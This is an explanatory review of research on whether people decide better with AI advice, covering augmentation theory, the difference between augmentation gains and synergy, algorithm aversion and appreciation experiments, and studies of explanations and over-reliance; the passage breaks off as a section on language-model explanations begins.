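# Do people and AI decide better together? Experiments and field studies that fall short of augmentation theory

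## What augmentation theory predicts and what counts as falling short

Augmentation theory is the view that people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems have different strengths, so a person working with an AI system should do better than either would alone. It applies mostly to work in which the AI system makes a recommendation and a person makes the final decision. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) write in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that this arrangement is slowly becoming normal in areas such as clinical diagnosis, credit assessment and driver assistance. Researchers have now run hundreds of experiments on it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found 420 eligible papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

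Augmentation theory predicts that people working with AI will decide better than either people alone or AI alone. Most of these experiments compare people who have AI help with people who have none, and only a minority also measure how the AI does alone. A study that makes only one of these comparisons cannot confirm the theory.

### Where the expectation comes from

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) predicted that people and computers in close partnership would "perform intellectual operations much more effectively than man alone can perform them". His evidence was a record of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time had gone into preparing to think, such as looking things up, plotting graphs and converting other experimenters' figures into comparable form. Licklider thought a computer could take over much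 of this work because it was fast and accurate, though it could do only what someone had programmed in advance. People were slower and less accurate but more flexible, so he expected them to set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He conceded that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most things, and guessed that the partnership could remain useful for 10 years or for 500.

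Two years later, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), by the engineer Engelbart, defined augmentation as an increase in a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. This included finding faster or better solutions and solving problems that had seemed insoluble. In his example, an architect works at a screen with a computer "clerk". The architect enters floors and walls and views the building from any side, and the computer calculates that one window will throw sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect makes every design choice. Both Engelbart and Licklider compared the partnership with the person working without a computer. Neither had much reason to consider how the computer would perform alone, since Engelbart's clerk could not have designed a building.

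In chess the machine could do the whole job, so the question did come up. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, the former world champion Garry Kasparov recalled wondering what would happen if people and computers played as partners, in "a synthesis of the best of man and machine". A 2005 "freestyle" tournament let entrants combine people and computers however they liked. Two American amateurs running three computers won it, ahead of grandmasters with strong machines. The blog post *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* reproduces his general conclusion from this result, that a weak player with a machine and a better process beats both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

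That is a bolder claim than Licklider's or Engelbart's, because the partnership now has to beat the machine as well as the person. It also rests on one tournament, with no controlled comparison. Chess programs kept improving, and in a later book, quoted in Collins's *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, Kasparov wrote that machines will be better than people at chess for the rest of human history. A person may still be able to add something to a chess program, but doing so is harder when the program is much stronger, because the person has to spot the rare position in which it is wrong.

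Management writers applied the idea to the workplace, usually contrasting augmentation with automation, in which the machine does the job in place of the person. *Intelligence Augmentation* (Paul, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) reviews this writing. It quotes Raisch and Krakowski's description of people and machines that "combine their complementary strengths" to "multiply their capabilities", and traces the expectation of superior performance to books by Brynjolfsson and McAfee, Davenport and Kirby, and Daugherty and Wilson. It also adapts a scheme of Jarrahi's that divides a task between person and machine. When the outcome is uncertain, for instance, the machine identifies anomalies and the person uses intuition to pick the less risky course. Such schemes plausibly describe what each side is good at, but they don't measure what happens when the two work together. The paper also notes that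 many researchers see augmentation, at least in some fields, as a stage on the way to automation.

### The premises

The argument for expecting the pair to win needs two premises:

1. People and AI systems err on different cases.
2. Someone can tell, case by case, which of the two to trust.

If both are true, the pair will beat both the person and the AI system, because it can use the person's answer where the AI system is wrong and the AI system's answer where the person is wrong. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, gives much the same requirement for whole tasks: people must be better at some parts and AI at others, and each part must go to whichever does it better.

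There is decent evidence that people and AI make different errors. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, cite work in which the two often made different kinds of errors. Steyvers and Kumar describe a study of classification tasks that paired people with people, AI models with AI models, and people with AI models. The mixed pairs could beat both other kinds as long as the accuracy gap between person and model stayed below a threshold, which was higher when their predictions were less correlated.

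But in that study a statistical rule combined the predictions. When an AI system advises a person, the person has to do the combining, and the study doesn't show whether people do it well. Steyvers and Kumar distinguish two reasons a partnership can fall short. The person may have had nothing to add, because the AI system was far more accurate and their errors overlapped too much, or the person may have had something to add but made poor decisions about when to rely on the AI. To tell which, they propose comparing the person's final decisions with a statistical combination of the person's and the AI system's independent answers. If the statistical combination is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone, and the person's final decisions are not, then the two could have done better together but the person didn't combine the answers well.

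Augmentation theory assumes that people can tell whether to trust themselves or the machine, and this assumption is also more demanding than it was in 1960. In Licklider's account, the machine did the preparatory work and the person judged its output. In most of the decision experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024, the person and the AI system each make a complete decision about the same case. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems in their data, the person decides last, after seeing the AI system's input. The person then has to judge a finished answer from a system that may be better at deciding the case.

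### Two baselines

Any statement that a partnership "works" needs a baseline. One baseline is the *unaided person*, meaning people who do the task without AI. The other is *AI alone*, meaning the AI system's output with no human change. An *augmentation gain* is the amount by which people do better with AI than unaided people do. *Synergy* is joint performance above the better of the unaided person and AI alone. If H, AI and HAI stand for the performance of the person, the AI system and the two together, then:

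- augmentation gain: HAI > H
- synergy: HAI > max(H, AI)

Terms vary between papers. Vaccaro and her co-authors call the gain "human augmentation", and many computer scientists call synergy "complementarity" or "complementary team performance".

Synergy is a stricter test than augmentation only when the AI system is more accurate than the unaided person. In that case, the person and the AI system together must beat the AI system's accuracy to show synergy, but only the person's accuracy to show augmentation, so a result can show augmentation without synergy. When the unaided person is more accurate, both tests require beating the person's accuracy.

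In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people with AI outperformed the AI system alone on one task but not on another. Both tasks used the same design and pool of participants, and the AI system was 73 per cent accurate on each. On spotting fake hotel reviews, unaided people scored 55 per cent and people with AI scored 69. One could truthfully report that result as a gain of 14 points over unaided people, or as a loss of 4 points from letting people change the AI system's answers. On classifying images of birds, unaided people scored 81 per cent and people with AI scored 90, which is better than either unaided people or the AI system alone.

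A gain over the unaided person is often easy to achieve. Steyvers and Kumar point out that many studies achieved one by giving people advice from an AI system that was more accurate than they were, so they could have improved by always following it. They add that this raises the question of why a person should take part at all, leaving aside ethical and legal reasons. Many experiments can't address that question. Of the 1,955 effect sizes in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues could compare only 171 with the AI system working alone. The rest can't show whether there was synergy.

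### One hundred yes-or-no cases

A small example shows how the gap between the two baselines arises. Suppose that a person and an AI system each answer 100 yes-or-no questions independently, with these results:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 60 | 10 |
| **Person wrong** | 20 | 10 |

The unaided person scores 70 and AI alone scores 80. Because there are only two possible answers, they disagree only when exactly one of them is right. This happens in 30 cases, with the AI right in 20 and the person in 10. Someone who always picked the right side would score 90, from the 60 cases both got right plus the 30 disagreements.

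If the person now sees the AI system's answers and chooses, they can make two kinds of mistake where the answers disagree. *Over-reliance*, in common usage, means accepting AI recommendations that are wrong. *Under-reliance* means rejecting AI recommendations that are right. The joint score is 90 minus the total number of these mistakes.

Suppose the person follows the AI system in 20 of the 30 disagreements but picks those 20 at random. On average, they follow two thirds of the right advice (13.3 of 20 cases) and two thirds of the wrong advice (6.7 of 10), which leaves 3.3 cases where they keep their own correct answer. The joint score is 60 + 13.3 + 3.3, or about 76.7. That is almost 7 points higher than the person's score alone, but more than 3 points lower than the AI system's score alone.

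Other ways of handling the same 30 disagreements give other scores:

| What the person does | Right advice accepted (of 20) | Wrong advice accepted (of 10) | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the AI | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Follows it in 20 cases, at random | 13.3 | 6.7 | 76.7 |
| Follows it in 20 cases, with some discernment | 15 | 5 | 80 |
| Follows it in 20 cases, with more discernment | 17 | 3 | 84 |
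| Always follows the AI | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| Selects perfectly | 20 | 0 | 90 |

Three of these people have the same *reliance level* (the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer), yet their scores run from 76.7 to 84. Changing the reliance level without getting better at selecting which advice to accept only moves the score between 70 and 80. The person who scores exactly 80 accepts three quarters of the right advice and only half of the wrong advice, which is just enough discernment to match the AI system.

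### The condition for synergy

The general rule follows in a few lines. Let B be the share of cases that both get right, D the share on which they disagree, p the share of disagreements in which the AI system is right, and q the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the right answer. Assume that the person keeps any answer on which the two agree. Then:

- joint score = B + D × q
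- AI alone = B + D × p
- unaided person = B + D × (1 − p)

B and D are the same in all three lines, so they drop out of the comparison. The pair beats AI alone only if q is greater than p: on disagreements, the person must choose correctly more often than the AI is right. In the example that means more than 20 times out of 30. The pair beats the unaided person as soon as q is greater than 1 − p, which means more than 10 times out of 30. Everyone who chooses correctly between 11 and 19 times shows an augmentation gain without synergy. (If the person is the more accurate side, the bar for synergy becomes 1 − p, and the person must choose correctly more often than they were right to begin with.)

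Compared with the person working unaided, the pair gains when the person adopts right advice and loses when the person adopts wrong advice. If the AI system is right in two thirds of disagreements, even adopting its advice at random improves on the unaided baseline. Compared with the AI system working alone, the person changes the result only by overriding it, and the pair gains only if those overrides are right more often than wrong. Random overrides of the same system will be wrong two times in three. Choosing at random therefore makes the pair better than the person alone but worse than the AI system alone.

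*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses the same breakdown in a more general proof, with the same threshold that when the two sides disagree, the team has to choose better than it would by always picking the more accurate side. The paper also derives a limit on how correlated the two sides' errors can be before synergy becomes impossible. That limit depends on an assumed model of how confidence relates to correctness, and the paper's simple formula for it holds only near chance-level accuracy. The condition above requires neither that model nor near-chance accuracy.

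Overlap between the person's and the AI system's errors does limit what can be gained by choosing between their answers, though, and this limit can't be calculated from their accuracy figures alone. If the person is still right in 70 of 100 cases and the AI system in 80, but the person also misses all 20 cases that the AI system misses, perfect selection scores only 80, so choosing between the two answers can't achieve synergy. If their errors are instead statistically independent, the person is right in 14 of those 20 cases, and perfect selection scores 94.

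The example also leaves out some ways of working together. A pair can reach an answer that neither side gave at first if there are more than two possible answers, or if the person and the AI have a conversation instead of the AI giving a single recommendation. Ferrario and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both make this point. A person who works this way could in principle score above the ceiling for perfect selection.

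### How much a shortfall matters

A lack of synergy is not always a reason to remove the person. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) defend comparing the pair with the unaided person in settings where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If a doctor must sign the diagnosis, AI alone is not an option, and the useful question is whether the doctor does better with help. They add that a person may be worth including to guard against rare but very serious errors, even if average accuracy falls somewhat. Ferrario and colleagues object to synergy as a gold standard because it is a relative measure, so a pair that performs badly can achieve it if each member performs even worse alone. It also leaves out the time and effort people spend. These are fair objections to using synergy as the only test, but the prediction that the pair will beat both of its members is a claim about performance and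 still has to be judged on performance.

To compare results across tasks, researchers convert them into *Hedges' g*, the difference between two group means in units of their standard deviation, corrected for small samples. Values around 0.2 conventionally count as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If scores in the 100-case example had a standard deviation of 10 points, the random follower's score of 76.7 would give a g of about 0.67 against the unaided person and −0.33 against AI alone, before the correction. The real averages are fairly similar: 0.64 and −0.23 in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, and 0.53 and −0.35 in *AutoAnalysis*. The negative figure in each pair is the comparison with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

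The experiments and field studies support two findings: on average there is an augmentation gain but no synergy, and people follow recommendations without telling right ones from wrong ones well enough.

When the AI system is more accurate than the person, poor selection is enough to produce a gain without synergy, as the random follower's score shows. But a lack of synergy does not necessarily mean that selection was poor. People may have chosen badly, or the AI system may also have been right in nearly every case the person got right. Researchers need the answers to each case, not just the two average scores, to tell these explanations apart.

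## Forecasters who reject or follow an algorithm's advice

Psychologists compared people with formulas before anyone proposed that people and computers work as partners. In *clinical* prediction, a person reviews the information about a case and judges what will happen. In *mechanical* or statistical prediction, a formula combines the information by fixed rules. Paul Meehl's 1954 book reviewed 20 studies of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations. The formulas outperformed the people, according to *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015).

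A later meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than clinicians on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. In most of the rest, the two were similarly accurate, and clinicians rarely did clearly better.

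These studies compare the unaided person with the formula alone, so they don't show how well a person would forecast with the formula's output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, cite five papers from 1981 to 1999 for the observation that people often make a formula's forecasts worse by adjusting them. Dietvorst and colleagues also cite a 2009 survey in which only 31 per cent of 183 clinical psychologists used formulas for clinical predictions.

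### Betting on a model or on a person

The 2015 paper examined why people pass over a better forecaster. In its main task, participants played an MBA admissions officer. They used data such as test scores, interview quality and work experience to forecast real past applicants' percentile rank among their classmates. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same data.

Some participants first saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants next to the true results. Others made 15 forecasts of their own and saw how those turned out, a third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all of the next 10 applicants. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result earned $1.

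Participants were better off betting on the model than on themselves. In the first experiment, the model's forecasts missed by 22 percentiles on average and the participants' by 27, so the model's forecasts were worth $1.78 in bonuses and the participants' $1.38. In a second task, ranking US states by number of departing airline passengers, people's error was nearly twice the model's.

Seeing the model perform made people less likely to choose it in all four experiments that varied what people saw. Most participants who saw both sets of forecasts (83 per cent) had seen the model do better than the human, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. The drop was statistically significant in three of the four experiments even among participants who had seen the model do better. Dietvorst and colleagues call this *algorithm aversion* and attribute it to people judging a model's mistakes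 more harshly than a person's. Confidence in the model fell after people saw its errors, while confidence in the human forecaster usually did not fall, even though the human's errors were larger.

Seeing the model perform makes people less willing to bet on it, but some still do. In the larger airline experiment, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63 per cent bet on the model if they had not seen it perform and 55 per cent if they had. Across the experiments, though, most people who had seen the model perform bet on the human.

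Participants had to choose either the model's forecasts or their own and could not combine them, so their accuracy matched that of either the AI alone or the unaided person. These experiments therefore could not have produced synergy.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

In the follow-up, people could change the model's forecasts. The working-paper version describes a laboratory experiment in which 288 participants forecast high-school students' percentiles on a maths test. The researchers told them that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. The share who chose to use the model's forecasts was 32 per cent when they had to accept them unaltered and 76 per cent when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

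The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In an online experiment with 816 people, 71 per cent chose the model when they could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, 71 per cent when the limit was 5 and 68 per cent when it was 2. When they could not adjust it, 47 per cent chose it.

People who could adjust the model made smaller errors than people who could not, but Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to more of them using the model, so the smaller errors don't show that the adjustments helped. In one version of the airline task, people could overrule the model on any 10 of 20 forecasts. The share choosing the model rose from 47 to 77 per cent, yet the group was no more accurate than people given the all-or-nothing choice. Some who chose the model changed its forecasts considerably, and those who rejected it forecast badly.

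Giving people a little control over a model's forecasts is an easy way to get them to use the model, but they may not improve on it. A tight limit on adjustments helps mainly by keeping the final forecast close to the model's.

### Moving towards advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite tendency. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a final estimate. The *weight of advice* is the fraction of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

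weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice is 0 for a person who ignores the advice and 1 for a person who adopts it. Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds, receives the advice "163 pounds" and settles on 152. The weight of advice is (152 − 143) ÷ (163 − 143), or 0.45. If they had settled on 149, it would be 0.30.

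In the first experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a man's weight and all received the same advice of 163 pounds. (He weighed 164.) They gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when the researchers attributed it to an algorithm and 0.30 when they attributed it to participants in an earlier study. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged the earlier participants' estimates. People also gave more weight to advice attributed to an algorithm when they forecast songs' chart positions (0.37 against 0.21) and how much a stranger would like a potential date (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the dating result, and on average these researchers expected people to favour the human advice.

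A preference between two labels doesn't show whether people give an algorithm enough weight. For that one needs the best possible weight, which is simple to work out if both errors are unbiased and independent. Let v₁ be the variance of the person's own error, v₂ the variance of the advice's error and w the weight of advice. The expected squared error of the final estimate is

(1 − w)² v₁ + w² v₂

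and it is smallest when w = v₁ ÷ (v₁ + v₂). Advice from one equally good person deserves a weight of 0.5. The average of 314 such people has an error variance of v₁ ÷ 314, so it deserves 314 ÷ 315, or practically 1.

Logg and colleagues found that people can favour an algorithm's advice over another person's and still use it far too little. Participants gave a weight of 0.24 to the advice of one randomly chosen person and 0.34 to the advice of an algorithm that used the estimates of 314 people. These weights were too low by 0.26 for the person and about 0.66 for the algorithm.

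The formula also shows that numerical estimates allow a kind of synergy that yes-or-no answers don't, because they can be averaged. If a person guesses 150, the advice is 170 and the truth is 160, the average is exactly right. Under the same assumptions, someone who always gives the advice the best fixed weight will beat both the unaided person and AI alone on average, without judging which is right in each case. The gain over AI alone is tiny when the advice is much better than the person's own estimate, as with the average of 314 people.

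### How both results can hold

The experiments disagree less than their titles suggest. Participants in Logg's experiments never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that people in their 2015 experiments who had not yet seen the model perform also tended to choose it. They mainly documented a loss of trust after errors, although later authors often cite the paper as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms. Errors may not always have this effect. Logg and colleagues mention a 1999 study in which people continued to prefer the output of an "expert system" after seeing it err.

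The two teams also measured different things. Someone who moves 45 per cent of the way towards an algorithm's estimate has used it a good deal, but the same person might keep their own forecast if forced to choose between the two. In the follow-up, the share choosing the model more than doubled once people could adjust it, which suggests that the all-or-nothing choice accounts for much of the apparent aversion.

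People's willingness to use an algorithm's estimate also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task and asked people whose estimate should determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 per cent chose the algorithm's, compared with 66 per cent when the alternative was their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore overconfidence, which would probably lead the same people to discount a colleague's advice too.

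Experts appear to discount algorithmic advice more than other people do. In another of Logg's experiments, 70 national security professionals and 301 members of the public made the same estimates and forecasts. The public gave more weight to algorithmic than to human advice, while the professionals gave little weight to either. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's. The comparison is only suggestive, because the groups differed in much besides expertise (67 of the 70 professionals were men, for example). But later sections describe similar behavior in people doing their own jobs, including radiologists who gave AI predictions too little weight and judges who overrode risk scores.

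### Where the dispute stands

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* by Jackson Lu of MIT and seven co-authors, mainly examines how the type of task affects whether people prefer AI or humans. According to MIT Sloan, it covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, each comparing the two preferences in a particular setting. Coders rated how capable people would think AI was in each setting and how much the task called for personal treatment. In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, Lu says that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and that personalization is unnecessary, and otherwise prefer the human. Forecasting a product's sales meets both conditions, so people tend to prefer AI for it.

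This explanation accounts for much of the disagreement between studies, including some of the effect of seeing errors, since a visible mistake lowers people's opinion of an algorithm's capability. It fits some results less well. Logg's participants gave the algorithm more weight even when predicting whether a particular woman would enjoy dinner with a particular man, which seems a very personal forecast. The task may have felt less personal because they were predicting someone else's taste and not choosing for themselves, but that possibility shows how much the explanation depends on the coders' ratings.

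Another meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), covers 440 effect sizes from two decades of experiments on consumers, with 76,142 participants. On average, participants were slightly averse to AI (d = −0.21, on much the same scale as Hedges' g). Zehnle and colleagues argue that the aversion depends heavily on context, is changing quickly and often reflects how researchers study it. The direction of the effect varied with the domain and with the label researchers gave the AI system, so the average is a poor guide to any single case. Few researchers in this field would now defend a general law in either direction, and asking whether people "trust AI" without naming the task is probably not useful.

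### Whether people follow the right advice

Both tendencies concern how much people use an algorithm, not whether they use it in the right cases. People who give its advice the same average weight can differ widely in accuracy, as can people with the same reliance level.

Suppose a person guesses the weights of two men who both weigh 160 pounds. For one man the person guesses 140 and the advice is 160. For the other the person guesses 160 and the advice is 140. The person and the advice are each off by 10 pounds on average. Here are three ways of using the advice:

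| Weight given to the right advice | Weight given to the wrong advice | Average weight of advice | Average error (pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 18 |

Someone who gives the right advice a weight of 0.9 does far better than either an unaided person or AI alone, and someone who gives it a weight of 0.1 does far worse.

Participants in the national security experiment received advice that Tesla had a 20 per cent chance of delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, and Tesla fell just short. The advice also put a 12 per cent chance on a North American or European government imposing sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of the year, which happened on 29 December. Someone who began at 40 per cent on both questions and moved towards the advice would have improved the Tesla forecast and worsened the sanctions forecast.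 The professionals' reluctance to take advice made their forecasts less accurate overall, but it could have helped them on a question like the sanctions one.

The betting experiments have the same limitation. Participants chose either the model or themselves to forecast all the cases, so the correct choice depended only on which was more accurate overall. Whichever they chose, the bet doesn't show whether they could tell which of the model's forecasts were wrong. Only their responses to each recommendation would show this.

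## Experiments that add explanations to AI recommendations

People who struggle to tell which recommendations are wrong might do better if they could see the AI system's reasons. Researchers in *explainable AI*, the field that designs these explanations, hoped that people would read each one and accept the recommendation only when the reasons were sound. In the 100-case example, this would move people from picking sides at random towards perfect selection.

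A rise in average accuracy does not by itself show that explanations help people judge when to follow the AI, because accuracy also rises if an explanation merely persuades people to follow a system that is more accurate than they are. To tell the two apart, researchers must look separately at cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

### Fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers had invented the fake ones. A simple model, which gave each word a weight, classified 87 per cent of the test reviews correctly.

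Eighty people saw each display, and each person judged 20 reviews. One explanation was a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the largest weights. Another showed two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake.

| What people saw | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The review only | 51.1 |
| The model's prediction | 61.9 |
| Prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7 |
| Prediction and heatmap | 72.5 |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is about 87 per cent accurate | 74.6 |
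| *Model alone* | *87.0* |

Explanations without the prediction improved people's accuracy only slightly. Adding the heatmap to the prediction raised their accuracy by more than 10 points, but so did telling them how accurate the model was, which didn't help them judge any particular review. The heatmap therefore probably worked mostly by persuading people to follow the model.

Other results support this reading. People followed the prediction 78.7 per cent of the time with the real heatmap and 73.4 per cent with one that shaded random words. The heatmap's content therefore mattered somewhat, but even random shading made people follow the model significantly more than when they saw only the prediction. People with the real heatmap were right 72.5 per cent of the time. Together with the model's accuracy and how often they followed it, this implies that they accepted about 79 per cent of its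 right predictions and 74 per cent of its wrong ones.

Lai and Tan are more hopeful, noting that people followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones with all five displays they compared. The difference was statistically significant for only two displays, neither of which was the real heatmap. People also followed the model more when told it was 50 per cent accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy, but this effect disappeared when they were also told that the model was correct "5 out of 10 times".

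This experiment left little room for synergy. Unaided people performed close to chance, so to beat the model they would have had to pick the right answer roughly nine out of ten times when they disagreed with it.

### An AI no better than the people

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, listed eight earlier studies, including Lai and Tan's, in which explanations had improved people's accuracy. In all eight, the AI alone would have done better than the people it was helping. They therefore ran an experiment in which the AI and the people were about equally accurate.

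Bansal and colleagues used three tasks. In two, people judged whether a beer review or a book review was mostly positive or negative. In the third, they answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), each with four possible answers. In pilot studies, people working without AI were right on 87 per cent of the beer reviews, 85 per cent of the book reviews and 67 per cent of the LSAT questions. The researchers selected 50 reviews of each kind on which the AI scored 84 per cent. The AI scored 65 per cent on the 20 LSAT questions.

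About 100 people took part in each condition. Some worked unaided. All the others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and most of them also saw one of these explanations:

- **Top answer only:** the case for the AI's recommendation. For reviews, this meant highlighting the words that most influenced it.
- **Top two answers:** the case for the recommendation and the case for the next most likely answer.
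- **Adaptive:** the case for the recommendation when the AI was confident, and for both answers when it was not.

For reviews, the researchers tested software-generated explanations and an adaptive version in which a researcher chose the highlighted phrases. All the LSAT explanations were short arguments that a researcher wrote or adapted from a test-preparation book.

Every group with AI help outperformed both unaided people and the AI alone. On beer reviews, unaided people scored 82 per cent, the AI 84 and people who saw its recommendation and confidence 89. Adding explanations did not significantly improve the results, and people who also saw the case for the top answer scored 88. The human-chosen highlights did no better, although on beer reviews 70 per cent of those who saw them called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence.

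The averages combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the top answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If an AI is right 84 per cent of the time, a gain of 1 percentage point when it is right offsets a loss of about 5 points when it is wrong, so explanations can make people much less accurate when the AI is wrong without lowering their overall score.

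The exception was book reviews, where explaining the top answer raised accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes on books, so participants learned to be wary of it. In a sample of written comments, 30 per cent of book-review participants reported mostly ignoring the AI, compared with 11 per cent on the LSAT.

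Synergy in every condition looks like a counter-example to the first finding, but the design made it much easier to achieve. When a person and an AI are equally accurate on yes-or-no questions, the person only has to pick the right side in slightly more than half of their disagreements. Participants also learned after each answer whether they had been right, and they could earn extra for beating the AI's score. (Later sections cover the pooled evidence on explanations and feedback, and a reanalysis of the data from this experiment and Lai and Tan's.)

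### Making people think first

In Bansal's experiment, people saw the recommendation from the start, which may have anchored them to it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways of making people think before they saw or accepted the AI's advice. They doubted that people evaluate each explanation, since doing so takes effort. People may instead form a general impression of the AI's competence and treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent.

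In the experiment, 199 online workers were asked to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI gave the right advice in 75 per cent of cases and otherwise missed the main source of carbohydrate. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of these also saw a note when the AI was uncertain. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. The researchers call these three designs *cognitive forcing* and found no significant differences between them.

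The results for picking out the right ingredient were:

| | Right, all meals (%) | Right when the AI was wrong (%) | Followed the AI when it was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42 | 49 | n/a |
| Explanation shown immediately | 56 | 8 | 64 |
| Cognitive forcing | 57 | 27 | 48 |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance and more than tripled their accuracy on meals where the AI was wrong. They still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, their accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72 to 67 per cent, which cancelled most of the gain. Both groups scored well below the 75 per cent the AI would have scored alone.

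People also rated the forcing designs as more complex and gave them slightly, but not significantly, lower average ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system. People who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its design by user satisfaction could easily pick the one that led to more over-reliance.

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Forcing reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions from 77 to 57 per cent among high scorers and from 50 to 37 per cent among low scorers, though the second drop was not statistically significant. They conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already do better at the task, and warn that it could widen the gap between the groups. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because when the AI was wrong,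 accuracy at picking out the ingredient rose by 21 points in the high group and 17 in the low group, both significant gains. The groups differed more clearly on the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement, but hardly anyone got that right when the AI was wrong. Only the high group liked and trusted the forcing designs less.

### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) are less pessimistic in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against what they stand to gain, and that earlier experiments had mostly used explanations that took about as much effort to check as doing the task. Someone who has to read a passage to check the AI's explanation might as well answer the question unaided or accept the AI's answer.

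In a simplified version of the argument, let e be the chance that the AI is wrong, b the value of a right answer and c the effort of a check that always catches and corrects an error. Checking is worthwhile if e × b is greater than c. Explanations should therefore reduce over-reliance when they make checking much easier (lowering c), and higher stakes should reduce it by raising b.

Researchers used mazes with four possible exits to test whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI. A simulated AI named the right exit 80 per cent of the time and highlighted a path to its chosen exit as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, it reduced over-reliance and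 improved accuracy.

Further experiments varied the effort of checking the AI and the reward for a correct answer. Written directions ("left, up, right"), which people had to trace through the maze themselves, did no better than the recommendation alone. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. People also over-relied less when each correct maze earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. If the AI is wrong in one maze in five, checking it perfectly adds an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower.

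These results show that over-reliance isn't inevitable, but the maze is an unusually favourable case. Anyone can see that the AI is wrong if its path goes through a wall, whereas highlighting words in a hotel review can't prove that the review is fake. Much of the difference between the experiments is probably explained by how hard the explanations are to check, and whether they can be checked at all.

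Explanations may also have side effects on people who do read them. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help, with or without an explanation of which features had influenced its recommendation. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Greater perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. But it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a greater tendency to hold the AI responsible for the decision, which were both associated with more of these switches. The experiment randomly assigned only the explanations, so the links from trust and responsibility to behaviour are correlations.

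### Explanations from language models

The AI systems in all these experiments gave a label, a price class or an exit. A large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots, can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

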